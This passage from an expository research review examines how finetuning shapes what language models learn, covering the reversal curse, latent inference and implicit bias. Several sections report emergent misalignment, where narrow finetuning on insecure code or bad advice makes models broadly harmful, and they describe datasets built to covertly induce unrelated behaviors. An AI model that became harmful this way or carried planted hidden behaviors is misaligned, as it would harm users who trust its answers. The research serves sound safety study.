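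This is a good answer to the objection that no example rewards the name, but the evidence has gaps. The researchers compared the learned vectors with the obvious candidate, the difference between the network's activations for the real name or function and for the code name. The two were very different, and so were vectors from training runs that differed only in their random starting point. So training doesn't have to find one particular "Tokyo direction". The researchers also found nothing recognizable among the words that the Tokyo vector made more likely, though for a model that had learned to choose the safe option, those words included "cautious" and "lowering".

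One result goes against the sufficiency claim. A model finetuned with LoRA in a single layer could answer questions about the hidden function and, to some extent, the hidden city, while a model with LoRA in all layers had almost no such ability on either task. The all-layer model could have learned the same small change, and the latent would have been just as useful to it. Wang and colleagues think the single-layer model did better because it was less able to memorize details of the training set. If that is right, the latent formed because restricting LoRA to one layer made memorizing harder. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it finetuned GPT-3.5 for Treutlein and colleagues, so the same restriction may or may not have helped there.

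The vector does help with the efficiency claim, which needs an independent measure of how large a change is. A vector in one layer is a very small change, and it is enough for both the training task and questions about the hidden variable. The claim still needs a measurement of the smallest change that memorizes the same examples, which Wang and colleagues did not make.

### Models that describe their own behavior

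Some hidden variables concern the model's own behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned models on choices between a risky option and a safe one, without labeling which was which. According to Wang and colleagues, the models could then report that they preferred risk. A general preference for risk makes every training choice easier to predict, so under this account, training should produce one. As with the cities, no training example required the model to describe the preference.

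Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with open models. In separate experiments, models learned to take risks, to write insecure code, and to play a game in which they had to get the other player to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and measured how often the answer matched the trained behavior.

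| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Game with "ring" | Game with "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA in every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| The smallest LoRA, in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One trained vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

One vector worked nearly as well as finetuning every layer. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost at right angles, and a model with one of them described the other behavior correctly only 10% to 22% of the time.

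The models could therefore describe themselves correctly without any general ability to observe what they do. A vector that pushes a model towards risk would make it choose the gamble and also answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. This is the same explanation as for Tokyo, and it makes the reports less remarkable than the word "self-awareness" suggests. The word game is harder to explain this way, because the model never says the secret word during the game. Scores were also lowest on that task.

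### Broad traits from narrow data

Training data can also change a model's behavior on subjects the data never mention. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight such datasets from two further papers by Betley and colleagues, including one of nineteenth-century bird names and one of insecure code.

Adopting a nineteenth-century persona would lower the loss on old bird names, but so would memorizing the names. The steering vector may explain why the model adopts the persona, because the network already has the concept "text from the nineteenth century" and one push towards it helps with every name in the set. Ye and colleagues list competing explanations, some based on personas learned in pretraining and others on the geometry of the network's activations. These are hard to test against each other with a few dozen examples,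 so the researchers built a program to search for more. It produced 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but each induce one of eight unrelated behaviors.

In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read 64 of the datasets picked a behavior that the data induced, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A language model did so in 86%. The search selected for datasets whose effects are hard to identify by reading, so people would probably do better on ordinary data.

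Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found more regularity. They finetuned Qwen and Llama models and measured how often each showed a trait, such as unsafe behavior, inside and outside the training subject. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the results fell close to one straight line across model sizes and families. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along the line, so a model that learned the trait less well in the training subject also showed it less elsewhere. We would expect this if one internal change produced the trait in both settings.

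But restricting finetuning to the later layers changed the slope of the line for unsafe behavior. Those models still learned the behavior in the training subject but showed less of it elsewhere. Two models can therefore do about equally well on their training data and differ in how far the trait spreads. Similarly, Gemma's answers about hidden functions depended on which layers Wang and colleagues trained.

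### Planting the concept first

If existing concepts matter this much, giving a model a new concept beforehand should make it learn related behavior faster. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested something close to this in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They used three fictional chatbots, two from an earlier study and one of their own. Pangolin answers in German whatever the language of the question, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They finetuned GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers that describe each chatbot but include no examples of its replies.

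They then trained the model to adopt Axolotl's habit of using words that begin with vowels, finetuning it over seven rounds on ordinary answers with a rising share of such words. The model that knew the descriptions reached an average share of 50% after four rounds, while a copy of GPT-4o that had never seen them needed seven. The descriptions didn't make the vowel-heavy answers more useful for lowering the loss, but they seem to have made the behavior easier for training to reach. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, showed no such benefit, and the experiment covered only one chatbot.

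After the early rounds, the model said more often that it was Axolotl, but this declined from the second round and fell below its starting level by the sixth, even as its use of vowels kept rising. The researchers note that later training may have overwritten the descriptions. Either way, the model could increasingly use a latent while stating it less often.

In a separate experiment, the model saw example replies in its prompt and was asked its name. This task requires abduction, which is reasoning from observations to the explanation that best fits them. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more replies in German, compared with 49% with no replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini failed on all three. This result is weak evidence for or against the account, because the example replies were in the prompt and the model already favored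 Pangolin. The account's prediction also depends on whether any of the 300 answers required producing the name after a description. If none did, the model has to reverse a trained fact to give the name.

### How much comes from pretraining

Some of these comparisons hold usefulness roughly constant and vary how familiar the latent is. The distances to a small French city are as informative as those to Paris, and x+14 and 3x+2 received the same training. Models did better on Paris, the more familiar city, and on x+14, the simpler function. So when several latents would lower the loss about equally, concepts from pretraining largely determine which one the model learns. They also seem to determine whether it can describe the latent in words.

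Pretraining can't explain the rest, because its data contains nothing about which city is City 50337, which coin favors heads, or what value a randomly named variable has. The models could learn these facts only from finetuning, and in each of the five tasks, using the latent lowered the loss on the predictions they were trained to make. This supports the limited claim that usefulness for the training loss is enough for a model to infer a latent, provided the network can already represent it and can't easily replace it with a memorized table.

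The five tasks don't test the necessity claim, because every hidden variable in them was useful. A control would state each distance in the question and ask the model to repeat it, so that knowing the location would not reduce the training loss. Coda-Forno and colleagues ran the equivalent control for reversal by leaving the source visible, and the models could no longer reverse facts. If a model trained on copied distances could still name Paris, the necessity claim would be wrong about hidden variables.

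## Does lower loss settle which solution a model learns?

In several of the tasks where models inferred a hidden variable, a memorized table would have lowered the training loss about as much as the variable did. When two solutions have the same loss, the loss can't explain why training reaches one rather than the other. Using a model small enough for a proof, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show in *Generalization or Hallucination?* what determines which solution the model learns.

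### Equal loss, different answers

Their training data are facts about invented people, including every person's home city but only some people's language. Everyone in Paris whose language is included speaks French. Suppose Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and Raul lives in Paris but his language is missing. The test is whether the model concludes that Raul speaks French. No training example requires that answer, and a model that memorized each example separately would have no training loss left to reduce.

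The model is a transformer with one attention layer. If we hold its attention fixed, it scores an answer by adding a weight for the person and a weight for the relation. The score of "French" as Raul's language is

W(French, Raul) + W(French, speaks)

where W is a table with a row for each answer and a column for each word the model reads. Huang and colleagues trained two versions of this model. The unfactorized version stores every entry of W as an independent number. The factorized version gives each answer a list of numbers o and each input word a list v, and computes the entry as their dot product, W(French, Raul) = o(French) · v(Raul). Real transformers use separate output and value matrices in the same way.

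With long enough lists, the two versions can represent the same tables. One experiment had 20 cities with four residents each, and the training data gave the language of one resident per city. Both versions reached zero training loss, but only the factorized version generalized, reaching zero loss on the languages of the other 60 residents. Huang and colleagues prove that, from a symmetric starting point, the unfactorized version's loss on those residents can't fall below log 20, or 3.0 nats, which is the loss from guessing among 20 languages.

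In the unfactorized version, Raul's column gets a gradient only from "Raul lives in Paris". That step raises the entry for Paris and lowers the entries for all the languages equally, so it doesn't favor French over Japanese. In the factorized version, training on Alice's two facts moves both o(Paris) and o(French) towards v(Alice), which makes them more alike. Training on Raul's city then moves v(Raul) towards o(Paris), and therefore partly towards o(French).

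### What counts as the smaller solution

Huang and colleagues call this difference an implicit bias, meaning a training method's tendency to reach one solution over another when both fit the data equally well. They prove that, over long training, each version approaches a solution that keeps some measure of the weights small while giving every trained answer a fixed lead over the wrong ones. The measure is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) for the unfactorized version and the nuclear norm (the sum of a table's singular values) for the factorized version. The nuclear norm is small when the table's columns repeat the same pattern. It arises because training keeps both factors small, and the smallest possible sum of their squared entries, for a given product, is twice the product's nuclear norm.

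A table with two people shows the effect. Three entries come from the training data, and x is free.

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The sum of squares is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0, so the Frobenius norm favors leaving the blank empty. The nuclear norm of a table this size is

√(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|)

which is 2.24 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at x = 1. A bias towards a small nuclear norm fills in "French" for Raul. (The real problem fixes the leads between answers, not the entries themselves, so this is only a simplified picture.)

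The table that generalizes is larger if we add up squared entries and smaller if we use the nuclear norm, so we can't tell which solution is smaller until we know how the network stores its weights. The efficiency claim is still testable, but using it to make predictions requires knowing the architecture as well as the data and the loss.

The same bias accounts for the reversal curse in this simple setting. Suppose the table has a row and a column for every word, and training on "Scholz chancellor" puts a 1 in the Scholz column. The chancellor column is empty, so it shares no entries with any other column, and adding the reverse link would raise the nuclear norm from 1 to 2. Raul's column already shares an entry with Alice's, so filling in his language makes the table simpler.

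That calculation matters because Huang and colleagues criticize a simplification common in earlier proofs, including Zhu and colleagues' proof of the reversal curse. Those proofs merge the output and value matrices into one table because this doesn't change what the model can represent, but merging them can change what the model learns. In the small case above, reversal fails with or without the merge, but the objection shows that a result about training can depend on a detail that looks harmless.

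The theorem also gives a lower bound on how strongly the factorized model generalizes. Suppose the training data include the language of m people per city and leave out the language of n others. If training answers have a lead of at least 1, the lead on an unseen language is at least √(m/n) or 1, whichever is smaller. In the experiment, the bound is √(1/3), or about 0.58. It doesn't depend on the number of cities, and any positive lead puts the right answer first, so a handful of examples can be enough to teach the association.

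The proof covers only one layer without pretraining, and for the factorized version it holds the attention fixed. It also describes the overall size of the weights after very long training, whereas finetuning starts from a pretrained network and usually stops early.

### True and false associations

The size of a solution's nuclear norm does not depend on whether what the model learns is true. Huang and colleagues finetuned five pretrained models on invented people, and each test paired five facts with five others. One test used real pairs of cities and languages. The others paired the cities with the wrong languages, countries with programming languages, professions with colors, and sports with kinds of music. The training data stated the first fact of a pair for everyone and the second for 20% of the people.

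The researchers then ranked the ten possible answers by probability and recorded the position of the one that fits the pairing, counting from 0 for the most probable. Random ranking would give an average of 4.5. A model that could only narrow the answer to, for example, the five languages would average 2.

| Model | City, real language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, color | Sport, music |
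|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2, 7 billion | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The models learned most of the arbitrary pairings to some degree, since 17 of the 20 scores in the last four columns are below 2. Some of those scores are only slightly below 2. Qwen apparently learned nothing from the wrong languages, though its scores varied widely between runs.

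Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary inferences hallucinations and argue that they come from the same mechanism as the correct ones. The training data support both equally. If everyone in France whose programming language appears in the data uses Java, then it is reasonable to guess that Raul, who lives in France, codes in Java. The association is false only because living in France doesn't cause anyone to use Java, and the loss doesn't reflect that.

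The two city columns are the most useful for judging whether usefulness for the training loss explains what models learn. Both use the same cities and languages, and learning the pairing would reduce the loss by about the same amount in each, yet every model did better when cities were paired with their real languages. Huang and colleagues think this is because the real pairs agree with what the models had already learned in pretraining. That fits a version of the efficiency claim in which efficiency depends on how far the weights move from their pretrained values, since the model doesn't have to learn a link it already has.

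### Measuring the narrow and the general solution

Finetuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it harmful on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model that gave bad advice only about medicine would fit the medical examples as well as one that had become harmful in general, so the loss on those examples doesn't explain the broader change.

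Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared these two solutions directly in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. One can test efficiency by comparing the loss each solution reaches when both change the weights by the same amount, and stability by comparing how well each survives small disturbances. In their summary of this work in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) say that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one on measures of efficiency and stability. This is the kind of independent evidence that the efficiency claim lacked for reversal and for hidden functions.

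Zhang and colleagues also looked for the narrow solution by finetuning a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using five learning rate schedules. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behavior on other subjects. The largest such gap was small and shrank as they evaluated more samples, as we would expect if it were mostly noise. In most combinations of model and dataset, broad misalignment rose as the loss on the narrow data fell.

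Ordinary finetuning therefore doesn't seem to find the narrow solution. But the schedule experiment used one model and one dataset, and varying the learning rate is a limited way to search for it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that are all broadly misaligned. They didn't measure the size of the weight changes in these runs.

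One of their datasets suggests that a general tendency to harm isn't the whole explanation. They finetuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site. The upvoted answers also caused some misalignment, though less than the downvoted ones, and a tendency to harm wouldn't make good answers easier to predict. Finetuning may have partly overwritten the models' earlier safety training, as Zhang and colleagues think can happen in general. The finetuning loss doesn't reward preserving that training, so the account allows it to fade but doesn't predict how much.

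### How general the general solution is

In the bilinear model of Zhu and colleagues, a gradient step on an input x changes the scores for another input z in proportion to x·z. If large networks behave similarly, harmful training should most affect prompts that the network represents much like the training prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction of this sort in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each of 822 user prompts was from the average training prompt in the model's activations before finetuning. Then they finetuned the model and had another language model score how evil its answers were.

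Prompts farther from the training data got less evil answers. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 means exactly opposite orderings. For models without the harmful finetuning, it was −0.07. The −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because the researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation. The language model's scores also agreed only moderately with human scores.

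Li and colleagues also rewrote the training examples without changing their content, turning medical advice into code that returned the advice, and insecure code into advice about programming. The rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5% after such changes. A solution like "be harmful" should not depend so much on whether the harmful content comes as advice or as code.

Li and colleagues found that models misaligned by different datasets shift their activations in nearly the same direction only when the datasets have similar formats. Earlier work had found a shared direction across datasets, which would suggest one general solution that training can easily reach. In Li and colleagues' tests, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, almost at right angles.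 Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model more misaligned.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples could undo the misalignment almost at once, but traces much of this effect to a difference in length between the harmful and the well-behaved responses. When the researchers equalized the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. An experiment meant to show how stable a solution is can therefore measure an accidental property of the data instead.

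This doesn't contradict the finding that the general solution is more efficient than the narrow one, but it means there may be no single general solution to compare. Each dataset may have its own most efficient solution, which spreads to whatever prompts the network represents in a similar way, so we can't assume that a measurement on medical advice also holds for code.

### Memorized biographies

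The choice between equally good solutions also affects facts in the trained direction. In a companion paper to their study of reversal, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on the same kind of invented biographies. At first, each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, starting with the birth date. The models memorized the text almost perfectly. The researchers then finetuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested them on the other half.

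The models answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly, averaged over the six attributes. They did best on birth dates, at 33%. Larger models, longer training and many finetuning settings made little difference. But when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Varying only the wording gave 41%. Using five random sentence orders with the same wording gave 70%, while a single random order per person gave 4.4%.

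The employer always came after the name, so the word order was right for these questions. If the account means that models learn to predict later words from earlier ones, the first models should have succeeded. A link from the name to the employer would have lowered the loss, but it mostly didn't form, so the sufficiency claim fails here.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the missing link between name and employer by training a simple classifier on the network's activations at different points in a biography. Before the sentence about the employer, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time, close to guessing, but just before the employer's name it did so almost every time. The model had learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, and not from the name alone. When the model was trained on five varied biographies per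 person, the classifier identified the employer almost perfectly as soon as the model had read the name.

The model can reach the same loss by linking the employer to the name alone or by spreading the fact across several cues. The efficiency claim predicts that it will spread the fact, at least in a simple linear model. Suppose that by the time the model reaches the employer, it has seen five cues that each identify the person, such as the name or the birth date combined with the birth city. To give the right employer out of 300 a probability of 99%, the cues together must give it a score lead of about 10.3. If the name supplies the whole lead, its squared weight is 106. If the five cues each supply 2.06, their squared weights add up to only 21, which makes this the smallest solution. But when a question then provides only the name, the lead is 2.06, and the right employer gets a probability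 of 2.6%.

Shuffling the sentences changes which solution is smallest. If the sentence about the employer comes first in any version, the name alone has to supply the whole lead in that version. With five random orders, this happens for about 60% of people. Accuracy is much higher than that, which suggests that the network also develops a common way of storing facts for everyone. Allen-Zhu and Li found something like this: when they varied the biographies of only some people, accuracy for the others also rose significantly. They don't test the explanation about shared cues, and real networks are not linear, but the calculation shows that the efficiency claim can predict both the failure and the repair.

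They also mixed questions about half of the people into the main training instead of adding them afterwards. The models correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. The loss did not require the models to link the names in this second half directly to their attributes. By contrast, mixing in reversed questions about 50,000 people had left accuracy on the others near zero.

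The difference between these two results fits the account if we include the efficiency claim. In the biographies, the model predicts the employer after seeing the name, so storing the employer under the name is one of the solutions that fit the text. The questions about other people favor that solution. The biographies never require the model to predict a name from a birth date or an employer, so the solutions include no link from those details to the name that reversed questions could favor.

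### One entity in two roles

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* offers a rival explanation of why models fail to reverse facts. It proposes that a transformer fails to connect an entity's representation as the subject of a fact with its representation as the object. Like Grosse and colleagues, the researchers point out that a network uses its lower layers to represent what it reads and its upper layers to represent what it predicts. If the network doesn't treat its two representations of "Tom Smith" as referring to the same person, it can't combine a fact and its reverse into one piece of knowledge. Cognitive scientists use "binding" to mean joining separate pieces of information into one concept.

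The main experiment changed how the network received entities as input while keeping the direction of the facts the same. The researchers trained transformers on pairs of inverse relations between invented entities. The training data stated every fact in both directions for one group of entities but in only one direction for the other group, which the researchers then tested on the reverse. At first, each entity was a single symbol with its own learned vector. Models with 1 to 18 layers learned to reverse the facts, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first.

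The researchers then gave each entity a name of two tokens, like a first and last name, with each token shared by ten entities. Models trained in the usual way to predict words scored 0.0% on reversal at every depth tested, with either tied or untied word vectors.

The success with single symbols is evidence against the necessity claim. The models could produce the source given the target for the test facts, although training never required it. A defender could again call this ability a by-product of shared weights, since the models used the same vector to read an entity and to predict it. The binding explanation is much the same, with the added claim that ordinary transformers fail to develop this kind of sharing when they have to recognize entities from their names.

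These results conflict with other studies, however. Coda-Forno and colleagues' next-token models also read each entity as a single token and saw almost all their facts in both directions, yet they answered almost none of the reversed questions. Zhu and colleagues' multi-layer transformer failed in a similar setting. The binding experiments used more entities and very long training (three million steps), and the researchers reported the best score on the test facts from any point in training. Any of these could explain the difference, and the last makes the successful results look somewhat better than they are.

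The paper gives a second cause, which it calls entanglement. The network builds an entity's representation from its name, so two entities with overlapping names share weights. If a and b are two entities and α and β are the activations from which the network builds their representations, a training step on both changes a by

−η‖α‖² × (gradient for a) − η(α·β) × (gradient for b)

If the activations have length 1 and α·β is 1/3, a third of the correction for one person also applies to the other. Facts about different people then interfere with each other during training, and this interference grows with the number of layers.

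To test the two causes, the researchers changed the model to predict the representation of the next entity instead of the words of its name, a design called JEPA. The same part of the network then produces an entity's representation whether the model reads the entity or predicts it. These models could reverse facts to a substantial degree, but deeper ones did worse. In deep models, performance fell almost to zero when 20 entities shared each name token. Replacing a layer with a very wide memory layer, in which different names barely overlap, improved performance a lot. Widening the network to about the same number of weights helped much less, so lack of capacity was not the main problem. In a standard transformer trained to predict words, the memory layer didn't help at all.

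These designs depend on knowledge that a developer usually doesn't have. The researchers had to know where in the text each entity's name ended and that each name belonged to exactly one entity. The explanation also addresses only why models fail to reverse facts, not why they infer hidden variables.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Existing experiments show that neither explanation is enough alone. The single-symbol models learned to reverse facts without any change to the trained direction, which the strict loss account can't explain. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the same network reversed facts when training sometimes hid the source and failed when the source was always visible, so a general inability to bind can't explain the difference. Even the successful models still appeared to store two separate entries per fact.

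A transfer experiment would show what the successful training changes. Researchers could teach a model one relation, such as who is married to whom, in both directions for a set of named people, and then teach it a new relation about the same people in one direction only. If the first stage had bound each person's two roles together, the model should be able to reverse the new facts too. If it had only added the reverse links needed to lower the loss, the model should fail to reverse them.

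Another experiment would vary how many facts appear in both directions in the single-symbol models' training data. If sharing one vector between an entity's two roles is enough for reversal, the models should reverse facts even when no fact appears in both directions. If they have to learn reversal as a rule, they should fail without examples of it. The efficiency claim predicts that the models start to succeed once applying the rule takes a smaller change to the weights than storing the extra facts separately. Researchers could check this by measuring the weights of models with and without the rule at the same training loss.

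## Where does the account predict wrongly?

The single-symbol models in the binding experiments learned to reverse facts even though training never required it. Other studies report abilities in ordinary pretrained models that don't seem to reduce the loss on any trained token, and some report that models failed to learn useful knowledge. A defender of the loss-usefulness account can explain many of these cases by pointing to pretraining. That explanation has value only if experiments could show it to be wrong, so we have to check in each case whether they could.

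### Working a function backwards

In the functions task of *Connecting the Dots*, every training document gave the input before the output, so the loss covered the probability of the output given the input, but not the reverse. The researchers then told the model that a function with a meaningless name had returned −76 and asked for a possible input. For the function x−1, the answer is −75. This looks like a plain reversal, and finetuned GPT-3.5 could do it.

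Some of the 19 functions make the test easy, because the researchers accepted any input that gives the stated output. If the function returns the remainder after dividing by 2, half of all whole numbers are correct answers. But the models could also invert x+883, where only one of about 4,000 possible inputs gives any particular output, so luck can't explain that result.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest two reasons why the reversal curse doesn't apply here. The functions are simple rules, whereas the celebrity facts pair new names with arbitrary descriptions. Pretraining has also taught the model to invert functions, and it can apply that skill to a new one.

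Both reasons fit the following reply. Finetuning connected a name to a rule, and the inversion question gives the name. The model can go from the name to "subtract 1", the direction it was trained in, and then add 1 using arithmetic it already knew. A closer parallel to the reversal curse would give the rule and ask for the name. The models succeeded at this too when tested, but the prompt listed five names, so a model could recall the rule for each and pick the one that matched.

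This reply leaves the account testable, because it rules out some results. If a model memorizes 198 arbitrary pairs of numbers under one name, the account predicts that it will not be able to give the input for a stated output, since there is no rule to invert. The reply also predicts which mistakes models will make when inverting. The models often defined x+5 as x+1, x+2 or x+3, so if inversion uses the same faulty connection, they should subtract 1, 2 or 3 from the output when they invert x+5. Comparing the two sets of answers would be enough to test this.

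### Choosing the name from a list

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, finetuned six chat models of 7 to 13 billion weights on the celebrity facts of Berglund and colleagues, leaving out the facts that appear in both orders. They asked each question in an open form and with four options, where guessing scores 25%. The open scores measure how many of the right answer's words appear in the reply. The table gives the range of scores across the six models.

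| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Name | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Description | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description first | Name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

In the second row, the models almost never produced the right name, but they chose it from a list about 70% of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models have learned that the name and the description belong to the same person, and that the reversal curse is a difficulty with recalling facts backwards.

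The account can explain this result more simply. The list puts the names in the prompt, so the model can recall a description for each of the four, which is the direction it was trained on, and compare these with the question. The models score about the same whether the question asks for the name or the description, as we would expect if both answers depend on the same links from names to descriptions. The models could instead be choosing the name that appeared most often near the words of the description, in either order. Lin and colleagues reply that this can't be the whole explanation, because the description-first facts also put names and descriptions together, and the models failed on those.

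The failure in the last row is a harder case for the account. One training fact described the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" and then gave his name, Uriah Hawthorne. Models trained on such facts could usually answer when asked openly who the composer was. When the same question came with four names to choose from, including the right one, they did no better than guessing, even though training had rewarded predicting that name from that description.

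To find out why, Lin and colleagues told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. Although these questions gave a description, the models began with a name 71% to 89% of the time. One wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and then chose him. The original chat models did the same with real celebrities. The names in the prompt also influenced the answer more than the descriptions did in the middle and later layers, according to a gradient-based measure.

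A model that starts from the names on the list has to go from name to description, a direction that training never taught for these facts. The trained direction therefore explains all four rows only if we add that models start from names. That habit can't be predicted from the finetuning loss. It presumably comes from pretraining, though Lin and colleagues leave its cause open.

The habit also persisted when the researchers extended finetuning from 3 to 20 epochs (passes through the data). They then added multiple-choice questions, with answers, about a second group of invented people. Accuracy rose for that group but stayed near chance for the original one. Learning to start from the description would have lowered the loss on the added questions, so the sufficiency claim fails here too, much as it did when 50,000 reversed questions taught models nothing about other people.

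### Equality between invented symbols

Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added new symbols to a model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors that represent them. The training examples were yes-or-no questions, such as whether one symbol equals another, and the loss covered only the answer. To test symmetry, they trained the model on "a = b" and checked whether it would accept "b = a".

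An earlier version of the study, *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (2025), reports that when the training data contained only the equalities needed to work out the answers, Llama 3 (8 billion weights) was right 75% of the time on symmetry and Mistral (7 billion) 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers argue that the reversal curse comes from the ambiguity of the word "is", which can state an equality or merely introduce a description.

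That explanation doesn't fit the other evidence. Models also fail to reverse "more dangerous than", and they fail on symbols for which the researchers supplied an explicit inverse relation. Neither case depends on the word "is".

The design of the experiment offers a better explanation. Both symbols are in the prompt and the answer is "yes" or "no", so the model never has to produce the source. Each symbol also has a single vector, which the model uses whichever side of the equals sign it is on. If the frozen network judged equality by the dot product of the two vectors, training on "a = b" would raise a·b, which equals b·a. A real network is more complicated, but the trained weights work like the tied table of four words, in which learning a fact always means learning its reverse. The symmetry result therefore supports the premise that the reversal curse needs separate weights for the two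 directions.

The effect is also fragile. Each score was an average over ten training runs. When the researchers averaged the vectors from those runs and tested the result, both models scored 47% on symmetry. With richer training data, averaging the vectors instead raised Llama's score to between 79% and 89%, while Mistral stayed at or below chance. According to the published abstract, the models mostly beat chance across the tests but didn't reason consistently on every question.

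The same study contains a small case of latent inference. The researchers trained vectors on comparisons such as "a < b" among ten symbols in a hidden order, along with examples of other properties of the relation. They then tested Llama on pairs it could connect only through other symbols. It was right 61% of the time for symbols two places apart and 90% of the time for symbols eight or nine places apart. If the model had chained the comparisons one by one, the distant pairs should have been harder. The result makes sense if training placed the symbols along a line, where neighbors are easy to confuse. The averaged vectors did form a pattern like that of Llama's own vectors for the numbers 0 to 99. A symbol's position on that line helps to predict every comparison that involves it, so under the account, training should find it.

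### Facts that change what a model does

Treutlein and colleagues describe two 2023 studies in which models changed their behavior after being finetuned on plain statements. In *Taken out of Context*, Berglund and others finetuned models on descriptions of chatbots, such as one saying that Pangolin answers in German. The models then imitated the described chatbot, although the finetuning data contained no examples of its replies. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans found that statements of fact in the finetuning data influenced what models wrote afterwards.

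These results seem to contradict the necessity claim. A model can predict every word of "Pangolin answers in German" without writing German, and no training example rewarded a German reply. A defender of the claim would say that the loss did reward a link from Pangolin to German, and that pretraining had already taught the model how a speaker behaves once the text has described him. The defender then has to explain how the model's existing abilities can use a newly stored link.

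In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied the mechanism in a simpler case. They finetuned OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights, on invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". They then asked it what language people speak in the city where John Doe lives. "Japanese" rose in rank among the possible answers during finetuning, although the model trained only on the facts.

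To find which parts of the network were responsible, they defined three scores. The simplest identifies the parts that store the new fact:

I(C) = R[W(C) ← W′(C)] − R

R measures how strongly the original model favors the right answer. The bracketed term is the same measure after replacing the weights of one component C with their finetuned values and leaving the rest unchanged. A component with a high score holds information about the fact. The other two scores identify what Feng and colleagues call extractive structures, which are the earlier parts that look up the fact and the later parts that turn it into an answer.

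For John Doe, the new link was mostly in the early and middle layers, at the position of his name. Later layers supplied the language of Tokyo. In a second dataset, the new fact came at the end of the chain. The model learned that John Doe was mayor of Tokyo, and the question asked for the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple. Early layers linked the temple to Tokyo, a fact the model already knew, and the new link from Tokyo to its mayor was in the late layers. Finetuning only the early layers let the model answer the first kind of question but not the second, and finetuning only the late layers had the opposite effect.

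Feng and colleagues propose that a network acquires extractive structures when it reads an implication of a fact it has already learned. If a model has learned that someone lives in Tokyo, and the next document mentions the language spoken where she lives, a circuit that looks up the city and then its language would help predict that word. If the implication comes first, the model has no stored fact to look up and can only memorize the answer. The researchers tested this by continuing a model's pretraining on the same material in different orders. When all the facts came after their implications, the model failed to draw implications from new facts. They found such order effects in OLMo and in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of similar size.

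This strengthens the account by turning "pretraining did it" into a specific claim about which predictions reinforced the lookup circuit, a claim that changing the order of the documents could refute. But it also shows that the account originally promised too much. Someone who knew every training document and every token in the loss would still predict wrongly without knowing the order of the documents. The learning rate matters too. Feng and colleagues often saw models draw the implications only at certain learning rates, and they concentrated on the rates where this happened most reliably.

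The explanation may also predict too much. People often restate a known fact in the opposite order, so pretraining must contain many documents in which reading a stored fact backwards would have helped. By the same reasoning, the network should have acquired a circuit for reversal. Reversal may differ because the circuits in these experiments look up a fact by the entity at its start, which the prompt names or the early layers supply. To reverse a fact, the network would have to search its stored facts for one that ends in a given description, and one pass through the layers may not allow this. The explanation therefore needs to cover what the network can compute as well as what would have helped in pretraining.

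### A measurement made before finetuning

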